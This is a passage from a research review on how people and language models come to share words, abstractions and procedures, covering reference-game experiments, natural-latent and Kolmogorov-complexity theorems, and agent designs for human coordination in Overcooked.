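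### Languages shaped by people, models and mixed pairs

Chains and communities can show what their members have in common and where people and machines differ. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of language models and 15 mixed pairs. All the models were Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. The participants learned random words for 15 pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. Over four rounds, they took turns naming a picture for their partner to pick out of four. They then named all 27 possible pictures, including 12 they had not learned.

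People found the words hard to learn and could reproduce only about 10 percent of them before the game began. The models, which had the full list of words in their prompt, reproduced 45 percent. Pairs of people still improved from 52 percent correct in the first round to 80 percent in the last. The models coordinated within the first round and then stopped improving. Mixed pairs reached 66 percent, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and still seemed to be improving at the end.

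The languages differed in several ways:

- **People** favoured short words and kept most of them distinct, with 84 percent of their labels unique. They varied the order of the parts and sometimes used more than one form for the same feature.
- **Language models** produced longer words in a more fixed order and often gave several pictures the same word. Only 62 percent of their labels were unique.
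- **Mixed pairs** produced languages closer to those of people in word length, variety and order. By one common measure, though, their words were less systematically related to the pictures than those of the model pairs.

In all three groups, pairs communicated better when similar pictures had similar words. Some people also showed number by repetition, so "pufepufe" meant two green shapes. Kouwenhoven and colleagues doubt that this counts as compositional, because it would quickly become impractical for larger numbers.

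The models' duplicate words may result more from the game than from the models themselves. If the three wrong pictures in each round were chosen at random from the other 14, a picture that shared its word with one other would appear alongside it only 21 percent of the time. A listener who guessed would still be right half the time, so the shared word would cause a mistake in about 11 percent of rounds. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the game, or the instruction to communicate well, may have put too little pressure on the models to keep words distinct. However, people kept more words distinct in the same game, so the game can't be the whole explanation.

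Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the models were the more flexible partners. That would fit the simulations by Navarro and colleagues, in which the learners who change least have the most influence on the result. But some of the resemblance to human languages may arise because each mixed pair included a person, whose own labels would look human anyway. The study also did not measure how strong either side's preferences were. Researchers could test this by starting a mixed pair with a language that models had already shaped and measuring how much of it the person changed.

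The models also faced a much weaker bottleneck than people, because they could look up all the other words in the prompt each time they named a picture. A model that keeps a complete record of its partner's procedures might likewise be under little pressure to break them into reusable parts. The experiment didn't test this, because each label named a whole picture and the task never required dividing a sequence of steps.

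## What theory guarantees about agreement between independent learners

The experiments so far measured how often people or machines agreed under particular conditions. A theorem could identify conditions under which two learners must arrive at matching abstractions, even if they never communicate. Griffiths and Kalish's result on chains of learners doesn't do this, because it gives the share of learners who end up with each system, not the system that a particular pair will have. Two other results come closer, one about the length of descriptions and the other about hidden variables in a model of the world.

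### Similar lengths in different languages

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language, so learners who use different languages could disagree about which procedures are simple. The *invariance theorem* limits the disagreement. For any two universal languages (languages that can express every possible computation), there is a constant *C* such that

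|K₁(*s*) − K₂(*s*)| ≤ *C*

for every sequence *s*, where K₁ and K₂ are its complexities in the two languages. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered the theorem independently in the 1960s.

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, give a short proof that starts with a numbered list of all programming languages. A universal language can run a program from language number *e* if the programmer writes *e* zeros, then a one, then the program. The shortest program in the universal language is therefore at most *e* + 1 symbols longer than the shortest one in language *e*. For language number 9, the prefix adds ten symbols, regardless of the program's length. If both languages are universal, the same argument works in the other direction.

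A difference of ten symbols hardly matters in a program of 20 million symbols, but it can change which chunks a learner prefers in a short task. In the simplified building task with *w* = 5, the total description length was 39 with tower chunks and 42 with scene chunks. If another learner's language can change each total by up to ten symbols, that learner could get 49 for towers and 32 for scenes, and would store scene chunks instead. Both learners are guaranteed to prefer the same chunks only if the first learner's totals differ by more than 20 symbols.

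More experience helps learners agree if the gap in savings between two sets of chunks keeps growing. When one set saves an extra symbol in every scene, 21 scenes are enough to guarantee that the learners rank the sets in the same order. But if "base and post" and "post and bar" always save the same amount, a small difference between the learners' languages can decide which one each learner chooses, however many towers they see.

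Kolmogorov expected description lengths in different "reasonable" languages to differ by hundreds of bits, which he considered negligible for a text like *War and Peace*. The twelve scenes in the simplified task contain 96 blocks of two kinds, so recording each block's kind takes only 96 bits. A difference of hundreds of bits could therefore be larger than the whole description.

Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that for any two sequences, someone can construct a language that reverses which one counts as simpler. They hoped that languages nobody had designed to favour particular sequences would agree better. To test this, they ran 4,096 small Turing machines (simple abstract computers) and 256 cellular automata (rows of cells that change by fixed rules), and ranked the three-digit strings of zeros and ones by how often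 each type of system produced them. The two rankings matched once they grouped strings that became identical when reversed or when their zeros and ones were swapped. However, the eight strings form only three such groups, so the rankings would match by chance one time in six.

The theorem compares the lengths of the shortest programs, not their contents, so even on longer tasks two learners could have descriptions of exactly the same length built from different chunks.

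### Same predictions, different concepts

Children can learn a new word from a few examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) cite this in *Natural Latents* as evidence that people's concepts largely match before they have words for them, and ask when one agent can be sure its concepts will translate into another's.

Their theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. They make identical predictions about these observations, but each explains them with a different *latent variable*, a quantity in the agent's model that neither observes directly. Alice's latent, Λ, is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

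- *Mediation:* for anyone who knows Λ, learning *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy:* *X*₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

For example, suppose a factory fills two boxes with blocks. The blocks across both boxes are either all red or all blue, and each box independently gets a random number of them, from one to six. Alice's latent is the colour. It meets the redundancy condition because opening either box reveals it. It also meets the mediation condition because someone who already knows the colour learns nothing about one box by counting the blocks in the other.

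Bob thinks instead about which of four machines packed the boxes. Two pack only red blocks and two pack only blue. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, because anyone who knows the machine can work out the colour. The reverse isn't true, because the colour leaves two possible machines. The guarantee therefore covers Alice's concept but not the extra detail in Bob's. If both agents use natural latents for the same observations, each can work out the other's, so the agents differ only in what they call the values.

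Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's natural latent is a function of any latent Bob might use, as long as Bob's also meets the mediation condition. Both boxes contain the information about colour, and in Bob's model only his latent connects the boxes, so his latent must carry that information too.

They also prove that Alice has no other way to get this guarantee. Bob could use the full contents of either box as his latent, since each meets the mediation condition. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of each box's contents separately, which is the redundancy condition. She also needs mediation, because otherwise a "concept" that never changes would pass the test. Anyone can work out the value of such a concept, even though it explains nothing about the boxes.

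A coin flipped twice can fail the test. Suppose it comes up heads either 80 or 20 percent of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. Alice's latent is the coin's bias, and Bob's is the result of the first flip. Both assign a 68 percent chance to the second flip matching the first, and both latents meet the mediation condition. But a single flip doesn't reveal the bias, so Alice can't translate her concept into Bob's.

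### When the conditions hold only roughly

Few real concepts meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Let *ε*_med measure, in bits, how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation, and let *ε*_red be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after someone sees either observation alone. Someone who knows Bob's latent then has at most

*ε*_med + 2*ε*_red

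bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

In the coin example, one flip leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the bias. The bound is therefore 1.44 bits, which is useless because there was only one bit of uncertainty to begin with. If each observation is a run of 25 flips, the bound falls below 0.01 bits. Similarly, any moderately large portion of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of its temperature, so Wentworth and Lorell expect temperature to be an approximate natural latent.

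The two conditions need only hold approximately, but the agents' predictions still have to match. An earlier post, *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, describes how seemingly small differences between those predictions can make the theorem fail badly. Agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment, but collaborators may not have time. One reader also objected that two agents rarely see the same data.

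A reply under the post describes a version that avoids the loophole by using priors based on universal programming languages. The difference between the two agents' priors, in bits, then adds to the error. This brings back the difficulty with the invariance theorem, since a difference of a few hundred bits would make the bound useless for a short task.

### Why the theorem does not fix the cuts

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide what they observe into *X*₁ and *X*₂. The choice of division affects the bound. With 1,000 rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell expect a much better bound from treating the rolls as two batches of 500 than as 1,000 separate observations. But two cooks learning a recipe still have to work out where to divide the sequence of actions.

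If a cook always makes béchamel in the same eight steps, an observer who knows the recipe has no uncertainty about any step. A constant latent then meets both conditions for a natural latent wherever the observer divides the recipe, so all 128 possible divisions qualify. If the cook sometimes makes velouté, the natural latent might be which sauce the cook is making. Anna and Carla could agree on the sauce and still disagree about where the roux stage ends.

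Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* covers models with many latent variables at different scales. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* shows that agreement between two natural latents is a special case of agreement in this theory. The more general result can match each concept only together with the broader concepts above it.

*Research directions in condensation* gives an example close to the question of where to cut. In a random walk, a walker moves one place left or right at each step with equal probability. Once the walker's position at a given moment is known, the earlier route doesn't help predict the later one. A learner can therefore cut the walk at any moment, store the position there, and divide each part again in the same way.

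Suppose one learner stores a random walker's position after step 3, and another stores its positions after steps 2 and 4. If the positions after steps 2 and 4 differ, the walker must have been halfway between them after step 3. If they are the same, it could have been on either side. Each case happens half the time, so the second learner is uncertain about the first learner's variable by half a bit on average. Knowing only the position after step 2 would leave a full bit of uncertainty. In general, a few of one learner's variables roughly determine one of the other's, so the learners can translate approximately between their variables even though nothing makes them choose the same ones.

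### Goals, actions and costs

Procedures also depend on things that a model of the world leaves out. *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery* (Qiu, Zheng and Zhang, 2024) treats a subgoal as something that selects actions without changing their effects. A driver who turns left at a crossroads ends up on the left-hand road, whatever the reason for turning. An observer who knows the current state and the action can't predict the next state any better by learning the subgoal. Two drivers can therefore agree about where every road leads and still divide their journeys into different subtasks.

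Qiu and colleagues define subtasks as the smallest set of routines that covers the demonstrations and uses different routines whenever the same state leads to different actions. After making a roux, a cook may add milk or stock, so at least two routines are needed. Two are enough if each can be a whole recipe. Storing the roux separately would take three routines, one for the roux and one for each way to finish the sauce. This definition therefore favours whole recipes, while a preference for short descriptions may favour reusing the roux. Even cooks with the same goals and demonstrations need a common standard for choosing routines if they are to agree on them.

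The actions available to each learner also matter. Two builders may agree about which towers will stand, but if only one can lift a finished tower, only that one can move it as a unit. The difficulty of search matters as well, since a machine that searches easily may not need the subgoals a person uses.

### What a theorem about procedures would have to add

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, prove a result that applies more directly to procedures. They model a written solution to a problem as the result of hidden choices among reusable modules. Some modules are skills, such as substituting one expression for another, and others determine which earlier result to use next. If two models give every possible solution the same probability, and both meet eight conditions, their hidden choices match at every level, apart from their names.

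One condition is that each choice must leave a recognisable trace. For example, someone solving 2(*x* + 3) = 14 may write *x* + 3 = 7 or 2*x* + 6 = 14, which shows whether they divided or expanded first. Other conditions require the coarsest variables that keep all the predictive information and rule out splitting them unnecessarily, which helps fix the level of abstraction in advance. Anna and Dénes could then still use different words for the roux, but the theorem might not apply to a learner who preferred another level of abstraction.

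The examples also have to vary. Kong and colleagues show that a learner who sees only one model solution per problem may be unable to separate the modules, because they always appear together. If a problem has four equally likely solutions and the learner sees only one, a model that gives that solution a probability of 100 percent fits the examples perfectly, even though the correct probability is 25 percent. More copies of the same solution would not reveal the mistake. Kong and colleagues' main experiments tested whether language models could solve new combinations of familiar operations, so they don't show whether two separately trained models have the same modules.

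For learners who choose a library by its total cost, a simple argument gives a sufficient condition for agreement. Let J₁ and J₂ be the two learners' costs, and suppose they differ by at most *δ* for any library. If the first learner's best library beats every rival by more than 2*δ*, the second learner must prefer it too:

J₂(best) ≤ J₁(best) + *δ* < J₁(rival) − *δ* ≤ J₂(rival).

In the simplified building task with *w* = 10, tower chunks cost 54, scene chunks 72 and no chunks 96. The margin is 18, so learners choosing among these three options are certain to agree if *δ* is below 9. With *w* = 5, the margin is 3, and agreement is guaranteed only if *δ* is below 1.5.

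A useful theorem would have to show that *δ* is small and the margin is large. That means limiting how much the learners can differ in the tasks they expect, the actions they can take, and the weight they give to memory, search and mistakes. It would also have to show that both learners search well enough to find the best library. The environment can help create a large margin, as when most routes pass through the same door.

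No theorem of this kind can guarantee agreement when there is a tie, because the margin is then zero. Learners need a shared tie-breaking rule or some communication. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the broader question of what kinds of structure agents with overlapping experience can reproduce with minimal communication. If two cooks know that they are choosing between two ways to divide a recipe, one yes-or-no answer is enough. Identifying one of the 128 ways to divide the béchamel takes at most seven answers.

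## Whether language models form conventions with people

Two cooks who divide a recipe differently can agree on one division by asking a few questions, if each adapts to the other's answers. Researchers have mostly used the *repeated reference game* to test whether language models adapt in this way. Two partners see the same set of pictures. One partner, the director, describes a picture, and the other, the matcher, tries to pick it out. The same pictures appear repeatedly, so the partners can build on descriptions that have already worked.

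The pictures are often *tangrams*, figures made of triangles and other simple shapes. Each figure can look like many things. In an example from *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), people shorten "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" to "the dinosaur". A different pair may settle on a different name. Psychologists call such an agreement a *conceptual pact*, because it belongs to two particular partners and may last for only one conversation. Many studies of language models call it a convention.

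Researchers look for rising accuracy, shorter messages and stable wording. They measure stability by *lexical overlap*, the share of words that two successive descriptions of the same picture have in common. If "the ice skater" becomes "ice skater", two of the three distinct words appear in both, so the overlap is 2/3. High overlap is not enough, since a director who repeats the same 60 words every time gets a perfect score without reducing anyone's effort.

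### Names for objects and names for procedures

In a reference game, each picture is already a separate object, so the partners only have to agree on what to call it. The pairs who built block towers also had to work out which blocks to treat as a unit. A model could therefore do well in a reference game and still divide a recipe into different units than its partner does.

Nearly all the tests of language models concern objects such as tangrams, baskets, photographs or household items. *COCORELI* (Bhar, Naim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to procedures with a construction game in which a language-model system is the Builder and places screws, washers, bridges and other parts on a three-dimensional grid. In the most demanding task, the system builds a structure from step-by-step instructions and must then reproduce it in a new place or with different attributes. The paper's own system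 can store the structure as a set of parts and spatial relations, leaving colour and position open. This tests whether a Builder can reuse a unit defined by the task, but not whether an Architect and a Builder would choose the same unit.

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) examines conventions of action in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and hints are limited. Its artificial players were mostly simple rule-based programs. The study calculated how often a play should fail if the player used only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. Pairs of people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than that, people paired with a program failed 16.4 points less often, and pairs of programs failed 0.6 points more often. People evidently got more from their partner's choices than the literal content,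 but this doesn't prove that they shared a convention, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap.

### Pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, compared all three kinds of pair in a tangram game. They kept data from 109 students. The artificial partner was OpenAI's GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. Each pair played five blocks of ten turns, and each of the same ten figures was the target once per block. One partner described the target and the other tried to pick it out, and they swapped roles every turn. After each pick, both saw the target and the matcher's choice.

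| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 in the last block |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |

The two copies of GPT-5 improved fastest, reaching 86 percent in the second block, and by the end their descriptions overlapped about twice as much as people's. But they still wrote almost as much as at the start. Jones and colleagues point out that a language model can look back at every earlier description and loses nothing by writing a long one, so it has no built-in reason to be brief.

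The mixed pairs did much worse than either pairs of people or pairs of models. People and models differed in how they described things. Analogies such as "the ice skater" made up 68 percent of descriptions in pairs of people but only 5 percent in pairs of models, where the rest mostly listed shapes or mixed shapes with analogies. Directors normally kept more of a description's wording after it had succeeded than after it had failed, but GPT-5 showed no clear sign of doing so when its partner was a person.

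To test whether style explained the gap, Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment with 142 people. They told some copies of GPT-5 to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. The mixed pairs' messages became about as short as those between people, and accuracy improved slightly. Fifty-nine percent of these participants thought their partner was human, but accuracy and overlap were still clearly lower than in pairs of people. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions were brief, accurate and consistent with each other, although the researchers had developed the instructions by running such pairs.

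Long messages were therefore not the main obstacle. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need compatible ways of interpreting the pictures. If one partner sees a dancer where the other sees a bird, shortening the description won't help, and describing the triangles one by one may work better.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the study with baskets, came out slightly earlier and analysed 89 pairs. The director saw 12 baskets in a particular order and described them one by one so that the matcher could put them in the same order. The partners could chat freely. They played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time, and kept the same roles throughout. When a person was paired with a model, the model was the director in some pairs and the matcher in others. The model was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned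 off.

Pairs of people rose from 80 percent accuracy to over 90 percent while using fewer words. No other kind of pair improved significantly:

- **Two models** fell from 92 to 77 percent. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and did not cut back.
- **A model describing to a person** started at 85 percent, then lost an average of 15 points per round.
- **A person describing to a model** had the lowest accuracy at the start, with no improvement, and exchanged far more words than two people did.

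In one of these conversations, a model asked whether a rabbit-shaped basket had "little feet". The person later included the feet in the description, but the model kept mentioning the red eyes as well. The person adapted to the model's words more readily than the model adapted to the person's. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes similar evidence from a study by Blevins, in which people's wording moved towards a language model's about as much as it does towards another person's in written exchanges. A person and a model may therefore come to share words mainly because the person adapts.

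### Why two models improved in one game and not the other

Across the studies, people and models worked poorly together, and models didn't shorten their descriptions unprompted. When models were paired with each other, accuracy rose by 43 points with tangrams but fell by about 16 with baskets, though the two games differed in several ways.

| | Tangrams | Baskets |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Swapped every turn | Fixed |
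| Task | Pick one figure at a time | Put 12 baskets in order |
| Conversation | One description, no reply | Free chat |
| Feedback | After every description | Between rounds |
| Model | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5.2, no reasoning |
| Two models' accuracy at the start | 56% | 92% |

The starting points explain some of the contrast, since two models that already place 92 percent of baskets correctly have little room to improve, but they don't explain why accuracy fell. Zeng and colleagues found that directors sometimes described baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. If the eighth basket should be the picnic basket and the director describes the rabbit, a matcher who understands every word will still put the wrong basket in eighth place. The director has lost track of the task, even if the two agree on names. The tangram game left less room for this error because directors described only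 one target at a time.

Reasoning may also matter. When Zeng and colleagues turned it on, the accuracy of two copies of GPT-5.2 did not fall steadily, and in the last round it was 92 percent at the low and medium settings and 100 percent at the high one. However, they ran each setting at most twice, and in a single run one basket changes the score by 8.3 points. With reasoning off, accuracy still fell from 100 to 75 percent when the instructions were simpler. The decline therefore looks more like a weakness of the model without reasoning than a general inability to agree with a partner.

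Swapping roles could help because each partner both produces and interprets descriptions, so each can reuse wording that the other has used successfully. Immediate feedback also ties each description to the right picture. But neither study varied these features one at a time. A basket game with alternating roles and a tangram game with fixed roles would show how much the roles contribute.

Other evidence is closer to the basket study. *TRACE* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhao and Conwell in which pairs of people improved from 78 to 96 percent over six rounds of a tangram game, while pairs of models drawn from five leading systems formed no comparable conventions. All these reference games used models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about newer models.

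### Agreement without a shared history

Two copies of one model may use the same words because they have adapted to each other or because they had the same training. Galton raised the same difficulty about societies with a common ancestor. Wang and colleagues tested for it with *pseudo-dyads*, artificial pairs assembled from people or models who never played together:

1. Take a round from one real pair.
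2. Find a round from another pair about the same figure, at a similar point in the game and, where possible, with a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
3. Treat a speaker from each pair as if they had been partners.
4. Compare how often the real and artificial partners share wording.

Suppose one pair calls a figure "the dinosaur" and another calls it "the dragon". The real partners share a name, but artificial pairs made by mixing the two do not. Mixing the pairs makes no difference if everyone would have said "the dinosaur" anyway.

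One study used recordings of 42 pairs of people playing a game and had 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies play a typed version of it. It measured the share of turns containing wording that both partners used, and compared real pairs with artificial ones, whose members had not played together. For people, the share was about one turn in five, and the odds were 6.85 times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. If the share in real pairs is 20 percent, that ratio implies about 3.5 percent in artificial pairs. For GPT-5, the average was 97.9 percent in real pairs and 98.2 percent in artificial ones, so playing together did not increase the overlap in wording.

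Common training is therefore enough to explain most of the models' shared wording. The test could have missed a small effect of shared history, though, because GPT-5's scores were already near the maximum. Its turns averaged about 59 words or word pieces, compared with 7 for people. If each word or piece had a 6 percent chance of belonging to the shared wording, a turn of 7 would contain at least one 35 percent of the time, and a turn of 59 would do so 97 percent of the time. Counting the groups of related words that a pair shared in each round leaves more room for a difference. Real GPT-5 pairs shared about 3.4 and artificial pairs about 2.2, but the real pairs' dialogues were also longer, which gave them more chances to repeat each other.

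Dialogue length complicates the human result too. Real pairs of people played an average of 78 rounds, whereas the artificial pairs played about ten. A longer dialogue gives partners more shared words, so length may explain some of the sevenfold difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since people also shortened their descriptions as the game went on, and GPT-5 did not.

Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-5's failures came late in the game, which they interpret as difficulty using a growing history. But there were 45 failures in 45 sessions, and a session stopped as soon as a model revealed the two-letter code for the target. If most failures were of this kind, they came late because each one ended the game.

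The pseudo-dyad result does not account for the improvement that Jones and colleagues found. Their two copies of GPT-5 scored 56 percent in the first block and 99 percent in the fourth with no change in training, so something about playing must have helped. They may have formed agreements with each other, or each may have learned from the feedback how GPT-5 tends to describe these ten figures. Swapping partners between pairs halfway through would distinguish these possibilities. If accuracy stayed high with a new copy that had played the same game in another pair, the agreement was not specific to the partner.

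Different models have less training in common than copies of the same model. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the four combinations scored between 8 and 63 percent in the last round, again with at most two runs each. A model's success with copies of itself is a poor guide to how it will do with any other partner.

### Choosing alike without talking

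A simpler way to study shared preferences is to remove communication. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term *focal point* for an option that people choose because it stands out to everyone. When people try to name the same number from 1 to 100 as a stranger, they often say 1, 50 or 100. Partners who had to divide a recipe at the same points without speaking would also need focal points.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that about 50 people had answered in earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There were three versions of each question. People could simply pick an option, guess what another person had picked, or try to choose the same one as a partner. The measure of agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer,

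CI = Σ *mⱼ*(*mⱼ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where *n* is the number of participants and *mⱼ* is the number who chose option *j*. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised score, which is about 1 for random choices. If six out of ten people choose one option and the other four all choose different ones, the probability is 30/90, or one in three. With five options, the score is 1.67.

| Average normalised score | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
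|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, just picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, just picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Models from the same family agreed about as often as people who were trying to match, or more often, but they agreed almost as much when they had no reason to match. People's scores rose by 0.73 and 0.98 when they tried to match a partner, while the models' rose by between 0.15 and 0.29. As with the pseudo-dyads, much of the models' agreement seems to come from their similarity rather than from taking a partner into account. When Aharon and colleagues pooled different families of models, people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions.

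More reasoning didn't help. At higher reasoning settings, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the lists, so two models following this rule would often choose different options.

Some failures involved cultural knowledge. When people tried to match a partner's choice from five times of the week, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the researchers told each model that it and its partner were from Nottingham, nearly all the models chose Saturday night too.

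Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida. The models tended to choose the first option. When the researchers advised them to choose the option most different from the rest, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. The advice raised the models' agreement with each other above people's in two of the three versions, but the models agreed on an answer that people seldom gave.

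The score measures agreement within a group, so it can't show whether people and models favor different answers. Suppose 80 percent of people choose Florida and 5 percent choose Ontario, while 95 percent of models choose Ontario and 5 percent choose Florida. Two models would choose the same answer about 90 percent of the time, and two people at least 64 percent of the time, but a person and a model would do so only about 9 percent of the time. The same could happen with procedures if models consistently divided a task at one set of points and people at another.

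### Learning from how people mention things again

Since models rarely shorten their messages unprompted, researchers have tried training them to do so. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) draws its training examples from the scripts of 2,000 television episodes. Software found places where characters mentioned the same thing again in fewer words. In one script, "the Seattle Christmas parade" later becomes "the parade".

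The researchers turned these places into pairs of continuations, one better and one worse. For a later mention, the better one uses the short phrase and the worse one repeats the long one. They used a second set of pairs to teach the opposite for first mentions, because a listener who hears only "the parade" won't know which parade it is. There were about 11,000 pairs for later mentions and 10,000 for first mentions.

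Hua and colleagues also taught the model to write a special marker before anything it had already mentioned, so that it would treat new and familiar things differently. They did this in a separate stage before training the model on the training pairs, and they penalized changes to its other predictions. They measured those changes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which McCarthy and colleagues used to compare the vocabularies of pairs of participants.

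The researchers tested the result with a game that used household items instead of pictures. The model had to describe one of four items without using any of their names, and another language model guessed which item it was. Each item came up six times. Google's Gemma shortened its messages by 26 percent, from 42 characters to 31, and Meta's Llama by 14 percent, from 48 to 42. Both also kept their wording more stable. Neither model had been trained on this game, so they had learned something more general than how to write television dialogue.

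Removing parts of the training shows what each one contributes:

| Version | Result in the game |
|---|---|
| First-stage examples only, with ordinary training and no marker | The models copied their first description almost word for word |
| Preference pairs only | Gemma's messages grew longer, and Llama's wording stayed unstable |
| Both stages, no marker | Weaker performance than with the full method |
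| Both stages, no penalty | Llama repeated itself almost exactly and was less accurate |

In another test, where models completed written answers from a document, the preference pairs alone did nearly as well as the full method, and slightly better for Gemma. The other parts of the method helped most in transferring the habit to a very different task.

Instructions were a poor substitute for training. When Hua and colleagues told models to shorten their descriptions every round, most did so but kept switching to new words. The models produced descriptions that were both short and stable only when given detailed instructions to reuse words from the previous description, and then to stop changing it once it could get no shorter.

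People still did better, ending at about 17 characters, but Hua and colleagues excluded from this figure the 35.5 percent of human speakers who kept changing their wording, perhaps because they misunderstood the instructions. In a similar game, Vaduguru and colleagues classed 9 of 30 human speakers as inconsistent with photographs and 6 of 12 with tangrams. People commonly form conventions in these games, but far from always.

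### Rewarding the shortest message that works

Vaduguru and colleagues had a speaker model and a listener model play reference games with four images, and tried four descriptions for each target. The training signal favours the shortest description that led the listener to the right image over all those that were longer or failed. They used no recordings of people forming conventions.

Suppose descriptions of 12 and 7 words succeed, while descriptions of 9 and 5 words fail. The 7-word description is then better than each of the other three. Counting only success would tie it with the 12-word description, and counting only length would favor the 5-word description, even though the listener picked the wrong image.

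This signal compares only descriptions from the same turn, so it doesn't directly train the speaker to write less than it did in the previous round. Descriptions probably get shorter over a game because of the listener. Once the listener has seen an image described, it can identify the image from fewer words, so the shortest successful description becomes shorter. The listener could also have matched a description to an earlier one and copied the answer without looking at the image. To prevent this, the researchers showed it the images a second time in a new order.

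They then tested the speaker with people, in 63 games with photographs and 60 with tangrams. With photographs, messages became 41 percent shorter over the game while success rose by 16 percent. With tangrams, messages became 29 percent shorter and success rose by 27 percent. By the last repetition, people also responded 52 percent faster with photographs and 35 percent faster with tangrams.

A speaker trained only for success was more accurate with people, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7 percent during the game. Much like the pairs of GPT-5, it reused its wording but never shortened it. A speaker trained only for brevity played with another language model as the listener instead of a person, and accuracy with photographs fell almost to chance (25 percent with four images).

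These results show that a model can form conventions that people understand without copying examples of people forming them. However, the tangram speaker's vision system had first learned from people's descriptions of such figures. This may have made its names easier for people to recognise, but it can't explain why the messages became shorter.

The model was the speaker in all of these games, so the person never had a chance to propose a name. The experiment therefore did not test whether the model would adopt a partner's word, which was a weak point in the mixed pairs. The reward also depends on there being an object to identify. With block towers, the reward would favour "long C" over a list of blocks as soon as the Builder understood the name. But if "base and post" and "post and bar" gave equally short and successful instructions, the model would have no reason to choose the grouping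 that its human partner already had in mind.

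## How to build agents that share people's procedures

A model that has learned to send the shortest message that works may still group the blocks differently from its partner. Designers who want a person and an agent to use the same units have four broad options, which differ in what people supply, what the agent learns and who has to adapt.

| Approach | What people supply | What the agent learns | Who adapts |
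|---|---|---|---|
| Build in people's subtasks | A list of subtasks | How and when to do each one | The agent, before it meets its partner |
| Train in a human-like preference | Examples of what people expect and how they describe it | A tendency to look for similar patterns | The agent, before it meets its partner |
| Let users define the units | Definitions | How far each definition generalises | The agent, during the work |
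| Teach people the agent's units | Time to study examples | Its own units, from practice | The person |

### Building in people's subtasks

In the video game *Overcooked*, two cooks fill a pot with onions, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and serve it. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version to study *zero-shot coordination*, or working well with a partner never met in training. A team earns 20 points per soup and has 400 time steps, or 80 seconds when a person is playing.

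Their agent, HA², has two neural networks. A *manager* picks the next subtask, and a *worker* makes the moves to carry it out. The researchers based the subtasks on everything that can happen when a player presses the game's "interact" button, such as taking an onion from the dispenser, putting an onion in a pot or serving a soup. The manager chooses from twelve subtasks, including "unknown".

The two networks learn separately. The worker gains a point when it completes the right subtask and loses one when it does something else or runs out of time. The manager learns from the points for soups. The program blocks any subtask that is impossible at that moment, such as putting down an onion the agent isn't carrying.

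This separation should prevent some bad habits. An agent that learns everything at once may, for example, learn to put an onion in the pot only when its training partner stands in a particular spot. HA²'s worker has no reason to learn this because its reward doesn't depend on the partner, and the manager can't learn it because it doesn't control individual moves.

The researchers compared HA² with two earlier kinds of agent that choose every move with a single network. BCP practises with a model that imitates human players, while FCP practises with a population of artificial partners of varying skill. They trained one version of HA² with each kind of partner, and trained every agent for 48 hours on the same type of processor.

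| Average score | Single network | HA² |
|---|---|---|
| Original kitchens, unfamiliar artificial partners, BCP training | 102.5 | 151.6 |
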